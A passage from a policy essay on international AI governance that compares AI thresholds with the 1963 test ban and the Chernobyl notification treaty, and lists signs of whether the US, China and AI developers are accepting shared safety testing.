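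The nuclear test ban is again a useful comparison. Talks had dragged on since 1958. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks to end all tests except those underground. They then opened the treaty to all states, and more than a hundred signed within months. But France and China stayed out, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980.

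The 1963 treaty also let a third of its members call a conference to amend it, but gave each of the three original parties a veto over any amendment. When other members used this right in 1991 to try to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States and Britain opposed the amendment and it failed.

A claimant therefore has no reason to oppose a deal between the United States and China, which would be much better than nothing. It should ask for a clause that lets other states join and another that lets a group of them call a conference. It should also ask for an amendment rule without a veto, though it should expect the two countries to refuse.

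### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, "when the costs of inaction become too great to ignore". The response to Chernobyl supports this. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and it took effect that October.

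The Chernobyl crisis quickly led to a treaty requiring a warning after an accident, but the treaty did not make any reactor safer. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994, and it set no precise technical limits. Negotiators could move fast in 1986 partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before.

The Hugging Face break-in was a small crisis, and it produced a proportionate response of speeches, company promises and a channel between two capitals. A larger crisis might not help states without frontier developers. In June, Washington responded to a security alarm by shutting foreigners out within days. A frightened home state could do the same again, taking control of its developers and telling other governments even less. For the worst dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, the crisis would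 itself be the catastrophe the threshold was supposed to prevent.

*The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the civil society group GPD, recommends working for the next two years on whatever is achievable, whether or not geopolitical conditions improve. This includes clarifying red lines, transparency guidelines and standard incident reports, with middle powers leading the diplomacy. The Chernobyl case supports this approach better than it supports waiting. A ministry with a finished draft on notification and a tested measure of biological risk could propose both within a week of an accident. Without them, delegates would probably sign whatever the home states had written.

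### Signs to watch

Several events in the coming months could show whether the home states and developers are becoming more willing to share control.

| What to watch | Acceptance is growing if... | Acceptance is shrinking if... |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | One of the two reports a serious incident and also warns the other countries affected | The press reveals an incident that neither government passed on |
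| OpenAI's proposed limit | Developers agree on one secret text and let an outside body supervise the test | Each company keeps its own scale, or relaxes the limit as it gets close |
| Evaluators inside companies | A developer admits testers chosen by a foreign government | Companies or Washington restrict the work to Americans |
| Chinese open models | A developer lets foreign institutes test a model before publishing its weights | China offers training and chips but no test results |
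| US legislation | A law recognises foreign test results or requires warnings to other states | A law forbids companies to share safety evidence abroad |
| UN Global Dialogue, May 2027 | American and Chinese officials discuss a specific threshold | Either government stays away, or keeps thresholds off the agenda |

Of these signs, a company's acceptance of a shared test would be good evidence, because the company could no longer choose a scale that makes its models look safe. Another speech by Xi about human control would be weak evidence, since he has made several without giving up anything. The strongest sign would be a developer holding back a profitable model because testers from a state without frontier developers had found it too dangerous, and its home state letting that decision stand.
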